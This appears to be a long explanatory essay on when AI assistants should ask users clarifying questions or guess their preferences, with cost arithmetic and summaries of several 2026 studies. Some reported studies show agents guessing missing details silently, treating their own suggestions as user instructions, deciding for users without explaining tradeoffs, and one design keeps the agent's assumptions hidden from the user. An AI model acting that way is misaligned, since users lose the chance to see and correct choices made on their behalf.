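When e is 0.3, guessing is better than asking as long as she would notice at least two times in three. Someone who reads confirmation emails carefully probably would. If the traveller files them unread, the assistant should ask, or at least state its assumption where she will see it.

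REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a language model to estimate the value of asking and of acting, allowing for the possibility that the user will correct it. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user who could correct a wrong answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation to reach a correctness score of 0.57 out of 1. A version that chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty needed 6.9 to reach 0.58. A third method, which kept asking until its confidence about what the user meant was high enough, used 12 and scored lower than REVOIR. REVOIR was also the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when the user could correct its answers.

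The simulated user is supposed to correct any answer that misses the point, but a designer can't count on users to be that vigilant. REVOIR also worked with an inattentive simulated user, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real people.

An assistant can also reduce L by committing to less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A travel assistant could hold a fare instead of buying the ticket, if the airline allows it.

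### Comparing the policies over three forks

The same arithmetic can be used to compare whole policies. Suppose the trip has three decision points, and at each one the assistant's best guess is wrong 30% of the time and a wrong choice costs $40. All the figures in this comparison are also invented. If the assistant guesses every time, the expected loss is 3 × 0.3 × $40, or $36.

Now suppose it starts with a survey of 20 questions. Each costs her only $1, because she is already at her keyboard and answers them all together. She hasn't seen the real options, though, so her answers still lead to the wrong choice 20% of the time. The survey costs $20 and the remaining mistakes cost $24.

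If the assistant asks at each decision point instead, she answers three questions at a cost of $5 each. Her answers lead to the wrong choice 10% of the time, which adds $12.

| Policy | Questions | Wrong choices | Total per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | $0 | $36 | $36 |
| Survey of 20 questions | $20 | $24 | $44 |
| Ask at forks | $15 | $12 | $27 |
| Survey, reused over ten trips | $2 | $24 | $26 |
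| Ask at forks, answers reused over ten trips | $1.50 | $12 | $13.50 |

On a single trip, the survey does worse than guessing because 17 of its 20 questions turn out not to matter. Even if her survey answers were as reliable as her answers at the forks, the total would be $32, still more than asking at the forks. With the answers as they are, the survey would need fewer than 12 questions to beat guessing and fewer than three to beat asking at the forks, which is too few to cover all three forks.

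If she takes ten similar trips, one survey covers them all and costs $1 less than asking again at every fork. But an assistant that can remember survey answers can also remember answers given at forks, and then asking at forks costs about half as much as the survey.

That last figure depends on the generous assumption that her answers about one trip are just as reliable for the next nine. If the answers she gave at the decision points were wrong more than about 22% of the time on later trips, the survey would be cheaper. The survey's $26 also depends on its answers not getting worse with time.

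Asking at the point of decision reduces the chance of error by 20 percentage points and costs $5, so it beats guessing only if a wrong choice costs more than $25. If all three choices were as minor as which train to take from the airport, the assistant should guess every time.

The comparison also assumes that the assistant recognises the forks. If it misses one and guesses, the total for asking at forks rises to $30, which is still the cheapest for a single trip. But if it asks two needless questions on top of the three useful ones, the total is $37, which is more than if it had asked nothing. With these figures, a needless question costs more than a missed fork, though that would change if L were higher.

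The 20% and 10% error rates matter a great deal when the survey is reused, but they have the least supporting evidence of the figures used. None of the survey experiments also tested asking at the point of decision.

### Getting the numbers from a language model

An assistant has to estimate e and L for each fork itself. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model do this during the conversation. The model starts with a set of things the user might want and gives each a probability. It considers a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, and predicts how a user who wanted each of those things would reply. It then adds each imagined reply to the conversation, estimates the probabilities again, and works out which action would then be best.

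In symbols, b stands for the current probabilities, and U(θ, a) is the value of action a to a user who wants θ. The value of acting now is the expected value of the best action:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

The value of a question q is the average of V over the possible answers y, minus what the assistant could get by acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b after hearing y) − V(b)

With the two kinds of traveller above and a fully accurate answer, this equals e × L. The assistant subtracts the question cost, asks the question with the highest positive result, and repeats the calculation. When no result is positive, it acts.

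The model therefore estimates e as its probabilities, but L comes from the values U, which the researchers mostly supplied in these experiments. In one test, the assistant played twenty questions, either to identify one of 100 animals or to diagnose one of 15 diseases based on real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. In another, it saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to pick one of three new flights for them. In the third, it shopped online from requests that left out details such as size or colour.

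Dong and colleagues compared the rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings of the last two. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with each question costing 0.05:

| Task | Never ask | Best fixed number | Best confidence threshold | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnoses | 0.70 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
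| Flights | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The scores are what remains after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. The first-row scores match a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the highest possible score is 20.

The flight test is the closest to the Lisbon booking. When the penalty for each question was only 0.01, the rule asked about 1.5 questions per user and made choices as good as those of an assistant that always asked four. A 90% confidence threshold led to almost twice as many questions as the rule and worse choices. For shopping, the rule had no advantage, and never asking was slightly better.

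Dong and colleagues say the rule matches or beats the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which seems generous. With GPT-4.1 and a low penalty for asking, the rule scored 14.14 on the animal and diagnosis games, while always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40. Their largest reported advantage is for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same games, 5.01 against 3.65 with a penalty of 0.05. A second table gives 4.05 against 3.79 for what appears to be the same setting.

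When they raised the cost to 0.20, the rule scored −0.96 with Gemini, while never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, because it includes the option not to ask. Gemini must have overestimated the value of its questions. GPT-4.1 seems to have underestimated the value of its questions with flights. At a true cost of 0.05, it scored higher when the rule assumed a cost of 0.01, and so asked more, than when the rule used the correct cost. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may estimate better. But the formula depends on accurate probabilities, and in a later test by Zhang and colleagues, an adapted version did not reduce the burden on users.

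REVOIR has the model estimate L as well. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts a response and rates how well the draft would satisfy a user with each of those wants. If the draft would satisfy the user under every guess, the model doesn't need to ask a question.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, in which users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, or drinks before food. It satisfied about half of these preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but asked one eleventh as many questions. When it could also learn from examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% for new users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before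 it started to cook, so its rule can also select questions for a short survey when the assistant can foresee which decisions will depend on the user's preferences.

Both systems look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful together. Suppose the traveller would choose the Madrid layover only if she wanted to see the city and had no heavy luggage. If neither answer alone would change the booking, each question has a value of zero and the assistant asks neither, even though both answers together might have saved her $270.

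A designer could start with rough categories for L instead of a separate estimate for each fork. A wrong seat might cost a few dollars, a wrong flight $40, and a non-refundable week in the wrong town several hundred dollars. A rough figure is often enough. At e = 0.3 and c = $5, for example, an L of $20 and an L of $200 would both justify asking. Records of what users later changed would help correct e, which otherwise tends to reflect majority tastes.

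### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. For a single decision, this can be equivalent to the value-of-information rule. If the user's answer will be accurate, the right level is 1 − c/L, or 87.5% for the flights, and it rises with the stakes. The assistant should ask when it is less than 50% sure if a wrong choice costs $10, and when it is less than 98.75% sure if a wrong choice costs $400. With a fixed threshold of 90%, it would ask about the $10 choice when it was 80% sure, to avoid an expected loss of $2, and guess about the $400 choice when it was 95% sure, with an expected loss of $20.

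Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two games, both with a question cost of 0.05. In the animal game, their value-of-information rule stopped after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. A 90% confidence threshold continued until the seventeenth question and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the model reached 90% confidence after nine questions, and the threshold rule stopped with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. With 10 points at stake, the value-of-information rule continued to the thirteenth question and correctly changed the diagnosis to constipation. Dong and colleagues selected these games as illustrations, so the games show how the rules differ but not how often the difference matters.

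The stated confidence can also be wrong. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If its stated confidence about the flights is 90% but it is right only 70% of the time, it will book without asking because it calculates an expected loss of $4, when the real expected loss is $12. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were reasonably well calibrated about animals and less so about diagnoses. The value-of-information rule takes account of the stakes, but it relies on the same probabilities, so it doesn't fix the calibration.

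A threshold also doesn't account for whether a question would help. For example, the assistant may be unsure which flight is better because it doesn't know whether the Madrid connection will be on time, but asking the traveller wouldn't help because they don't know either.

Letting a model think longer doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask, it asked very few questions at higher reasoning-effort settings, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether it needs more information.

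### Choices with no common scale

All these calculations assume that the traveller's money, time and comfort can be measured in the same units. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that sometimes they can't, and that an assistant built to find the best option then cannot recognise that the choice is hard.

Wang's main example comes from Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Neither option seemed better to him, but they weren't equal either. A small improvement to one of two equal options should settle the choice, but a slightly better chance of being useful in the war would not have settled his. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. A lighter example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. The same could be true of the two flights.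 If the traveller is torn between them and still would be if the direct one cost $10 less, she doesn't value them equally.

According to Wang, the usual ways of handling several goals can't detect this. One method weights each goal and adds up the results, so two options either tie or one scores higher. An assistant that values the traveller's time at $32 an hour puts nine hours at $288, calculates that the direct flight is $18 better, and doesn't ask. Another method lists every option that no other option beats on all counts. Both flights would be on that list, but they would also be on it if the direct flight cost only $10 more and nearly everyone would take it. Measures of uncertainty don't help either, because a model may also be split evenly between two options when it lacks information about the user's preferences or when the options are equally good.

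Wang doesn't apply this argument directly to language models, which can discuss a choice and call it hard. But the value-of-information rule puts a language model inside the kind of optimiser Wang describes. Some philosophers would reject Wang's starting point. They think hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better, which would make them cases of uncertainty.

Wang also suggests solving this by giving the assistant several reasonable sets of weights and treating the choice as hard when they rank the options differently. Suppose an hour is worth $26 under one set and $34 under another, so nine hours are worth $234 or $306. If the direct flight costs $270 more, Madrid is better under the first set and the direct flight under the second, so the assistant has found a fork. The rankings still differ if the direct flight becomes $10 cheaper, as they should if the options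 are incommensurable. If the direct flight costs only $10 more, it is better under both sets, and the assistant can book it. Wang hasn't tested this concept, and someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable.

This looks very similar to the calculation with two kinds of traveller, except that here she could reasonably accept either value. In the earlier case, one of the two was hers and the assistant didn't know which. The assistant can notice the fork without knowing which situation it is in, as long as it doesn't rely on a single fixed weight.

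The difference does matter once the assistant has noticed it. If she has no preference, neither flight is a mistake, so it is unclear what L would measure. Wang thinks that picking arbitrarily is fine for a choice as minor as Lisbon or Barcelona, and the same is surely true of most flights. If she says "either", the assistant should book one without pressing her for a reason.

Picking arbitrarily seems wrong for a choice like the student's. Suppose someone asks an assistant to reply to a job offer abroad, and accepting would mean leaving a parent who needs care. The assistant may find that no answer is correct, and so that guessing has no expected loss. It should still leave the decision to the person, who may need more time to think than a multiple-choice question allows.

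## Inferring preferences instead of asking

An assistant can look for evidence of the traveller's preferences, just as it looks up the address of her conference, but it will seldom find proof. If the evidence makes the chance of a wrong guess, e, small enough, the assistant should choose a flight and tell her what it assumed.

### Three places to look

The assistant can start with what similar people prefer. If most people who fly to conferences pay extra to arrive sooner, the direct flight is a fair guess for a brand-new user. This kind of guess will be wrong for anyone with unusual tastes.

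A user's past bookings, earlier answers and remarks in conversation give an assistant specific evidence of her preferences, and even a short record can help. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two well-chosen lottery choices predicted people's later choices as accurately as their written descriptions did.

The task materials are whatever comes with the request or is within the assistant's reach, such as attached files, a calendar, or the wording itself. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of a flag in a picture, which should be American next to the Statue of Liberty and French next to the Eiffel Tower. For the Lisbon trip, the layover would look better if the traveller had told a colleague in a message that she had always wanted to see Madrid.

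When evidence about a user's preferences conflicts, the assistant should give her current request more weight than her past habits, and her habits more weight than other people's.

### One question about ten preferences

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of an assistant that guesses a user's preferences from those of similar people. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. One group starts with yes for every preference and the other with no. Each preference then flips with probability p, so people in a group are similar but not identical. In a travel example, one group might like expensive activities and the other cheap ones, though someone in the second group may still want one expensive dinner.

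The assistant knows p and the sizes of the groups, but not which group the user is in. It can't ask about the group directly, because people may not know or may not want to say. Instead it asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's utility is

U = n − k − B

A question therefore burdens the user as much as one wrong guess about a preference. Under the rule e × L > c, a question about a single choice would never be worth asking, because e can't be more than 1. Questions can still be worth asking in this model because an answer about one preference also improves the guesses about the others.

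The following example applies their formula to a case they did not include. There are ten preferences, 60% of users are in the larger group, and p is 10%.

If the assistant doesn't ask, it gives everyone what the larger group likes. On average, it gets one preference wrong for each person in that group and nine for each person in the smaller group. The overall average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2 wrong preferences per person, which leaves a utility of 5.8.

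If the assistant asks one question, it assumes that the user belongs to the group that usually gives that answer. This assumption is right 90% of the time, and the assistant then gets an average of 0.9 of the nine remaining preferences wrong. When the assumption is wrong, the assistant gets an average of 8.1 wrong. The overall average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 8.1, or 1.62 wrong preferences, for members of either group.

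If it asks two questions and the answers point to different groups, they cancel out, and it falls back on the larger group.

| Questions | Wrong guesses, larger group | Wrong guesses, smaller group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 5.80 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 2.02 | 6.68 |

The second question prevents only 0.3 wrong guesses on average and carries a one-point penalty. It also increases the number of wrong guesses for the smaller group, because every tie is resolved against them.

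The first question is worth asking on average, but most users would be better off without it. Asking it lowers utility from 9 to 7.38 for each user in the larger group and raises it from 1 to 7.38 for each user in the smaller group. A developer who removed every question that most users found useless would remove this one.

Once the larger group makes up more than about 80% of users, asking nothing gives the highest average utility. At 90%, the average is 8.2 with no question, but one user in ten still gets nine preferences out of ten wrong. To take account of this, Park and colleagues also consider a measure of welfare that gives more weight to low utilities:

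W = E[U^(1−γ)] / (1 − γ)

E stands for the average over users and outcomes. With γ at 0, W is the ordinary average utility, and a higher γ gives more weight to the users who do worst. An assistant that maximises W may hedge, for example by putting both museums and cafés in an itinerary. The best number of questions rises with γ at first and then falls. In one case with 25 preferences and p at 10%, the best number is four when γ is 2, six when γ is 5, and two when γ is 10. It falls because each question also lowers the utility of the unluckiest users, whose other preferences the assistant still gets wrong.

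Park and colleagues then tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and set the penalty for each question at 0.3. A decision tree chose which kinds to ask about. Asking became worthwhile at three questions, and four gave the highest average utility. The best number rose to nine when γ was 5 and to all ten when γ was 10.

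That last result is hard to reconcile with the formula. Everyone likes exactly two kinds, so an assistant that guessed "no" to all ten would make two mistakes per person, for a utility of 8 each. Asking about all ten prevents any mistakes but subtracts 3, for a utility of 7 each. However much someone cares about equality, 8 for everyone is better than 7 for everyone. The result for the plain average, where asking a few questions did better than asking none or all ten, doesn't have this problem.

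### Learning which preferences go together

A system faces a cold start when it has no relevant history for a user, either because the user is new or because a familiar user brings a new kind of task. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one task can involve 20 to 30 possible preferences, of which a given user cares about only two to four. A survey covering all of them would mostly ask about things the user doesn't care about.

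The Pep system relies on correlations between preferences. It first learns from other people's complete preference profiles. It might learn that people who dislike a chatty tone tend to want formal definitions. With a new user, it starts from the average profile. The version that selects questions by information gain asks about the preference whose answer should be most informative. After each answer, Pep revises its estimates of all the other preferences and chooses the next question. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and a language model uses the profile to write a response.

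Pep predicts each preference c with a weighted sum:

v_c = β_c · z + ε

Here z represents the user's answers so far, β_c is a set of weights learned from other people, and ε is the error. The system has about 10,000 such weights for each subject area. Bose and colleagues compared it with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. One was simply instructed to ask questions, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

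They used questions about medicine, competition mathematics, common sense and social situations, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users per problem. A generic answer scores 0, and an answer written with the user's full profile scores 100. These are averages over the four areas:

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to ask | 5 | 25 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
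| Average preferences of other people | 0 | 75.5 |
| Pep | 5 | 80.8 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise the gap between Pep and the trained model, but the third row matters more to a designer deciding whether to ask at all. An assistant that asked nothing and assumed average preferences did better than the trained model, and Pep's five questions added only about five points.

Choosing the questions carefully made little difference. Five carefully chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between assuming average preferences and fully knowing the user's, and five random ones closed 21%. When Bose and colleagues removed what Pep had learned about how preferences go together, its questions helped much less, so most of the score came from knowing about other people's preferences.

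Pep adapted its questions to its users. When two users answered a question differently, it changed the next question 39–62% of the time, depending on the subject. The trained model did so 0–28% of the time, and in mathematics it asked everyone the same questions. In one example, a user asks why someone might walk to work and rejects a conversational tone. Pep then asks about formal definitions and finds all three of the user's preferences, while the trained model finds none.

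The simulated users answered from fixed profiles of preferences about style and reasoning, such as tone or detail, and no user had to weigh money against time. A developer would also have to collect complete profiles before the system could learn anything. Pep always asks five questions, even if the answers to the last two wouldn't change its response.

Relying on average preferences can also be dangerous. Bose and colleagues describe two people who ask what to do about a headache. Ibuprofen suits a marathon runner who wants fast relief, but a pregnant woman should avoid it and may not know that. Avoiding it is a hard requirement that most people with headaches don't share. L is so large here that the assistant should ask even when e is only a few percent.

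### What a user's history leaves out

An assistant with a long record of its user depends less on what other people like. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether phone agents can use such a record and notice what is missing from it. They gave seven agents a fictional user's history of 3,051 events in 26 apps, and 130 requests that left out details. If the user asks for a table at the usual restaurant tomorrow, past reservations show which restaurant, but not the time or the number of guests. The agents could ask a simulated user questions.

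Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 92% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but it got everything right in only 48% of the tasks. It was correct on 76% of the choices that could be settled from the history and 51% of those that required asking the user. No agent asked more than 0.35 times per task on average, or obtained more than 44% of the details it needed from the user. Between 23% and 40% of what the agents asked for was unnecessary or repeated.

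Many of these details are facts or requirements, but agents can overlook them just as they overlook forks. Ning and colleagues examined the failures of two agents and found cases where the agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway, and others where it didn't notice. One agent, asked to book a round trip without being told the dates, kept the dates the app had already filled in.

A longer history didn't solve this. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of the inferable choices right, up from 35% with no history, but the full history brought no further improvement. The share of necessary details it got by asking fell from 34% with no history to 21% with the full history. Having a history may have led the agent to guess details that the history didn't contain.

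Instructions to look for gaps and ask before starting helped much more. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, but more than half of its requests for information were then unnecessary. Ning and colleagues chose hidden details that differed from the apps' defaults where possible, so silent guesses probably fail more often in this test than in everyday use.

### Reusing an answer at another fork

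Suppose the traveller chose the direct flight to Lisbon and paid $270 to save nine hours. On her next trip, a direct flight costs $180 more and saves four hours. Her earlier choice suggests that an hour is worth at least $30 to her. The new flight costs $45 for each hour saved, so the assistant doesn't know what she would choose. If the direct flight cost $100 more, or $25 for each hour saved, the assistant could rely on her earlier choice and book the flight.

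If she had chosen the Madrid flight the first time, the assistant could infer that an hour was worth no more than about $30 to her. It could then reject the $45 rate without asking, but it would still need to ask about the $25 rate. It should store the two flights and their prices with her choice, because a note that she "prefers direct flights" would leave out the information it needs for the next decision.

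Her choice may also depend on circumstances, such as whether her employer is paying or whether she has to work the next day. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that stores when a preference applies and whether it is still in force. In a small test, an agent using these records correctly answered all ten questions about a preference that held only under certain conditions, compared with seven using plain records. When the user had withdrawn a preference, the agent had that information but still answered only one question in ten correctly, compared with none using plain records.

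An assistant also needs to remember whether the user accepted an idea or the assistant only proposed it. For *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches. The user accepts the proposal in one history and ignores it in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask in the second.

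Four small models got both cases right in at most 23% of pairs, whichever memory system they used. With the full conversation instead of stored notes, they got 3–14% right. Adding a label that showed whether the user had accepted a suggestion raised one model's result from 7% to 41%, but another stayed near zero. The assistant's own suggestions were often treated as the user's instructions. A travel assistant making the same mistake would suggest direct flights in January, get no reply, and book them all year.

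### Answers that go out of date

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often life events change people's preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described new experiences they had planned. For each experience, they rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale, before the event and again about two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 events, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. The share is probably lower for preferences in general, because people had picked preferences they thought might change, and some ratings may have moved for unrelated reasons.

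An assistant that forgot everything after each life event would discard many answers that still held. Current models tend to make the opposite mistake, keeping preferences that no longer hold. Li, Paranjape and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user, a woman who likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but never says so. The models then chose among five replies. When a preference had changed, one of the five suited the old preference.

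All 25 models picked the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, and ten models did worse than chance. Li, Paranjape and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points, so these models could use the new preference when it was stated but had trouble inferring it from the event.

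An assistant that asks only when it is unsure won't catch this kind of mistake. If the traveller has flown direct ten times, the assistant calculates a low e and doesn't ask, even if she has just left her job to study and now needs to save money. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) deals with such cases by letting the user correct the agent after it has acted, and using the correction to update its memory. Clarifying questions are for tasks where the agent knows it is unsure. A designer could also link stored preferences to the circumstances behind them, so that news of a new job or baby prompts the assistant to check the relevant preferences.

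Some preferences should expire. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one participant's companion still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Another thought a companion should remember a passing mood for a week at most, if at all.

### Preferences that spread too far

A preference can be up to date and still not apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user has the same preference and makes the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation, she can afford it. In the other, the credit on her wristband covers only coffee from the self-serve urn. In this second situation, Claude Opus 5 told her to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

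In the pairs of situations that Lu and colleagues scored, eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, applied the preference to both situations 71–92% of the time and answered both appropriately only 4–18% of the time. When the models could choose from four prepared replies, they chose correctly for both situations in 24–66% of pairs. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as advising one thing for someone alone and another for someone with company. Users might find such answers useful, so the low scores may somewhat understate how well the models serve people.

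In other tests, models ignored preferences. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, hid preferences in long conversations with simulated users. Models followed these preferences less well as the conversations grew longer and the hints more indirect. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences helped.

The two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues gave the model the preference in a short list, while Guo and colleagues made the model find it. Adding a reminder to solve the second problem could easily make the first worse, so it makes sense to test for both.

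Assistants can also turn one remark into a general trait. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), simulated users chatting about things like a dinner menu mentioned that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models recorded this in memory in 78–100% of cases, and GPT-6 Luna added advice to avoid making tasks feel overwhelming. Four of the five later left important information out of answers on unrelated subjects somewhat more often than they did with neutral memory, although part of the increase came from having had an earlier chat at all.

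### Telling the user what the assistant assumed

These guesses do less harm if the user can see and correct them. After booking a flight that she can cancel for free, the assistant could write: "I booked the direct flight for $790 because you paid extra to fly direct in March. The flight through Madrid is $520 and arrives nine hours later. You can switch for free until noon tomorrow." Unlike "I assumed you prefer direct flights", this message lets her see how much more the direct flight costs, why the assistant chose it, and how long she has to change it.

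The value of such a message depends on how many more mistakes it helps her notice. In the earlier invented example of a booking she can cancel, with e at 0.3, her expected loss is $6.75 if she would notice half of all mistakes without the message. If the message raises that to nine in ten, the loss falls to $2.55. Even if reading it costs her $1, the total is $3.55, less than the $5 cost of a question. If she can't cancel, the message loses this advantage, and the assistant should ask before it pays.

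Listing every assumption would be as tiresome as a survey, so the assistant should mention only guesses that could plausibly be wrong and would matter if they were. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a response relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct them. It helps to say where a preference came from, because a user is more likely to question "I gathered from your bookings" than "you told me."

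Without prompting, models don't reliably distinguish a preference for short answers from permission to decide for the user. Cahyono tested models on 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane to Edinburgh with two young children. With neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the tradeoff. After the user said they preferred short, simple answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked one without explaining the tradeoff in 38% of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%, and GPT-6 Luna in only 3%.

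Cahyono tried two remedies with anxious users who liked short answers and asked the assistant to keep things simple. Instructing the assistant to say when it had left something out made most gaps visible, but much of the information was still missing. Having the model list what the user must know, before it saw the user's profile, restored more of the information in four of five models. It also reduced the share of choices that DeepSeek made for the user from 60% to 15%, although there were only 20 answers in each condition.

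Some designs deliberately hide the agent's assumptions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for how agents remember users' interaction preferences, includes a setting in which the agent asks nothing and records its assumptions where the user can't read them. This suits someone who wants no interruptions, but if an assumption is wrong, the user has to find the mistake in the result.

If the traveller doesn't reply to the message about her flight, the assistant can keep the booking, but it shouldn't record that she prefers direct flights. She may have agreed with the assumption, or she may not have opened the message, so on the next trip the assistant should still treat that preference as its own guess.

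## Choosing the moment to ask in a long task

An assistant that waits to ask about a preference until a decision depends on it can have most of the work done by then. Suppose it is writing a 20-slide presentation about a software product and assumes the audience is executives. At slide 15 it has to decide whether to explain the security design in one sentence or three slides, and only then notices that it doesn't know who the audience is. If the user answers "engineers", the assistant must either rewrite most of the deck or hand over one that doesn't suit them.

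A serious objection to asking at the point of decision is that the answer may make earlier work useless. In a two-minute task, a late question wastes two minutes at most, but in a long task the waste depends on what the assistant did before it asked.

### How commitment reduces the value of an answer

Commitment is the share of the work that already depends on an assumption and that the assistant would lose, or find hard to undo, if the assumption proved wrong. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, use it to set a ceiling on what a late answer can be worth:

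VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of having the information at the start, VOI(t) is its value at a later point t, and C(t) is the commitment at that point, from 0 to 1.

Suppose knowing the audience from the start is worth $40, spread evenly over the 20 slides, and the assistant has no time to rewrite anything. After five slides for executives, C is 5/20, or 25%, so the answer is worth at most $30. After 15 slides, it is worth at most $10. But if the first five slides were ones both audiences need, such as the price list, C would still be 0 and the answer would keep its full value.

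In this example, C is a share of the whole deck, but Gulati and colleagues define it as a share of the actions taken so far. Under their definition, an assistant that has written only one slide, for executives, would have a C of 100%, and the answer would count as worthless even though 19 slides remain.

The bound also assumes that nobody can undo committed work. That is true of a non-refundable hotel booking, but an assistant that can rewrite a slide in ten seconds loses little by guessing wrong.

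The bound also treats an answer as equally good whenever it comes, which is a problem for preferences. In the invented comparison of policies, an answer given before the traveller saw the options cut the chance of a $40 mistake from 30% to 20%, and one given afterwards cut it to 10%. Leaving aside the cost of asking, the early answer is worth $4 (0.1 × $40) and the late one $8 (0.2 × $40). If C has reached 25% by the time of the late answer, that answer can still be worth $6. Waiting can be the better choice until C reaches 50%.

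For the Lisbon flights, C is 0 until the assistant pays for something. It can compare fares for an hour without committing to any, but paying for a non-refundable room takes a second and can fix the dates of the whole trip. So the objection applies much less to an assistant that only searches than to one that acts before it asks.

### Supplying the missing information at five points

To measure how the value of information changes during a task, Gulati and colleagues used 84 tasks from which other researchers had removed something the agent needed to know. The missing information could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or threshold), or context. The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real programs.

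The agents could not ask questions. Instead, they received a message partway through, written as if the user had just remembered something, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model had needed with full instructions. For comparison, the agents also did each task with full instructions and with no message at all. With three attempts per condition and three or four models, this came to more than 6,000 runs.

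Each case pairs one task with one model, and the scores are the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
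| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

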